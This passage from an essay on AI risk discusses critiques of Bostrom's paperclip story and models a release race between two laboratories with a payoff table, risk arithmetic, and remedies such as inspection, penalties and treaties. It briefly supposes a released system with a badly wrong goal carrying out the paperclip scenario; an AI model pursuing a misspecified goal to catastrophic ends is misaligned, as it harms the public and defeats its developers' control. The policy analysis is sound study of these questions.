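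Alexander objects that Chiang used the likeness between companies and the machine to dismiss the fear of AI. A fusion power station would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that people will never build one. The fear also did not begin in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was at Oxford. One of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was really writing about capitalism. Chiang found it ironic that people hoped to build a friendly superintelligence after failing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. Even so, that failure makes the machine more worrying, because if society can't align its companies, it has less reason to trust them to align their machines.

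Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, suggests that Bostrom's story works better as a fable about the people who build AI than as a thought experiment about a machine (quoted in Nielsen 2026, *Is AI the Paperclip?*). Carr thinks people are already harvesting the world's resources in a monomaniacal attempt to improve AI. That overstates the likeness, since investors can lose patience and towns can refuse to host data centres. But his version raises the question of why people who know about the danger would keep building AI.

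### Two laboratories that would rather wait

Suppose laboratories A and B have each built a powerful new system and would like another year to test it. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for each laboratory, with A's score first.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A releases early** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both like it best when both wait. If B is certain to wait, A does better by waiting too, since 10 is more than 8. But if B releases early, A loses its customers by waiting and would rather have 4 than 0. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will wait, A waits only when

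10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which means that *p* has to be more than two-thirds. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will wait, it releases early. B reasons in the same way, so both release and get 4, although each wanted to wait and would have done so if it had trusted the other.

Both laboratories chose to release their systems and neither wanted to hurt anyone, so the releases are neither accidents nor misuse. But if one of the systems has a badly wrong goal, the rest of the paperclip story can follow. The structural account explains why a laboratory released the machine, and the theory of goals explains what the machine did next. Without the wrong goal, the hurry to release might lead to nothing worse than some embarrassing faults.

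The example also shows why chances to intervene may not be enough. Richards and colleagues expect people to have many chances to notice the danger and intervene on the path to a dangerous AI. Both laboratories in the example have noticed the danger, but neither dares to stop alone.

How much difference one laboratory's good conduct would make depends partly on the number of laboratories. Suppose each early release has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With two laboratories, the total risk is 9.75 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent if one of them waits. With ten, one laboratory's waiting reduces the total risk only from about 40 per cent to 37. The ten-laboratory case is much closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by a structural risk.

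The right remedy depends on the scores. In the table, inspectors who could convince each laboratory that the other was waiting would solve the problem. If releasing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, inspectors would not help, because each laboratory would do better by releasing whatever the other did. A penalty of 5 points for early release would make waiting the better choice in both versions. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which version applies. When Amodei calls on the industry to "pace the frontier", he may be describing the first version, but an executive in the second could make the same appeal in the hope that his rivals would wait while he released.

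Narayanan and Kapoor think such races are an old problem with known solutions. American steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, caution has even been a commercial advantage. Waymo, which has a strong reputation for safety, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Laboratories may therefore overestimate what they would gain by releasing first. But no regulator can collect damages after human extinction, so a penalty would have to apply to the early release, before anybody knew whether it would do harm.

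If the laboratories are in different countries, there may be nobody to impose the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this than Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, because a country that neglects safety suffers most of the accidents itself. That comparison fails for a machine that can copy itself across borders, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed", but an adversary could say the same about the United States.

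Governments have occasionally escaped this kind of trap by treaty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences for thirty years until the United States withdrew.
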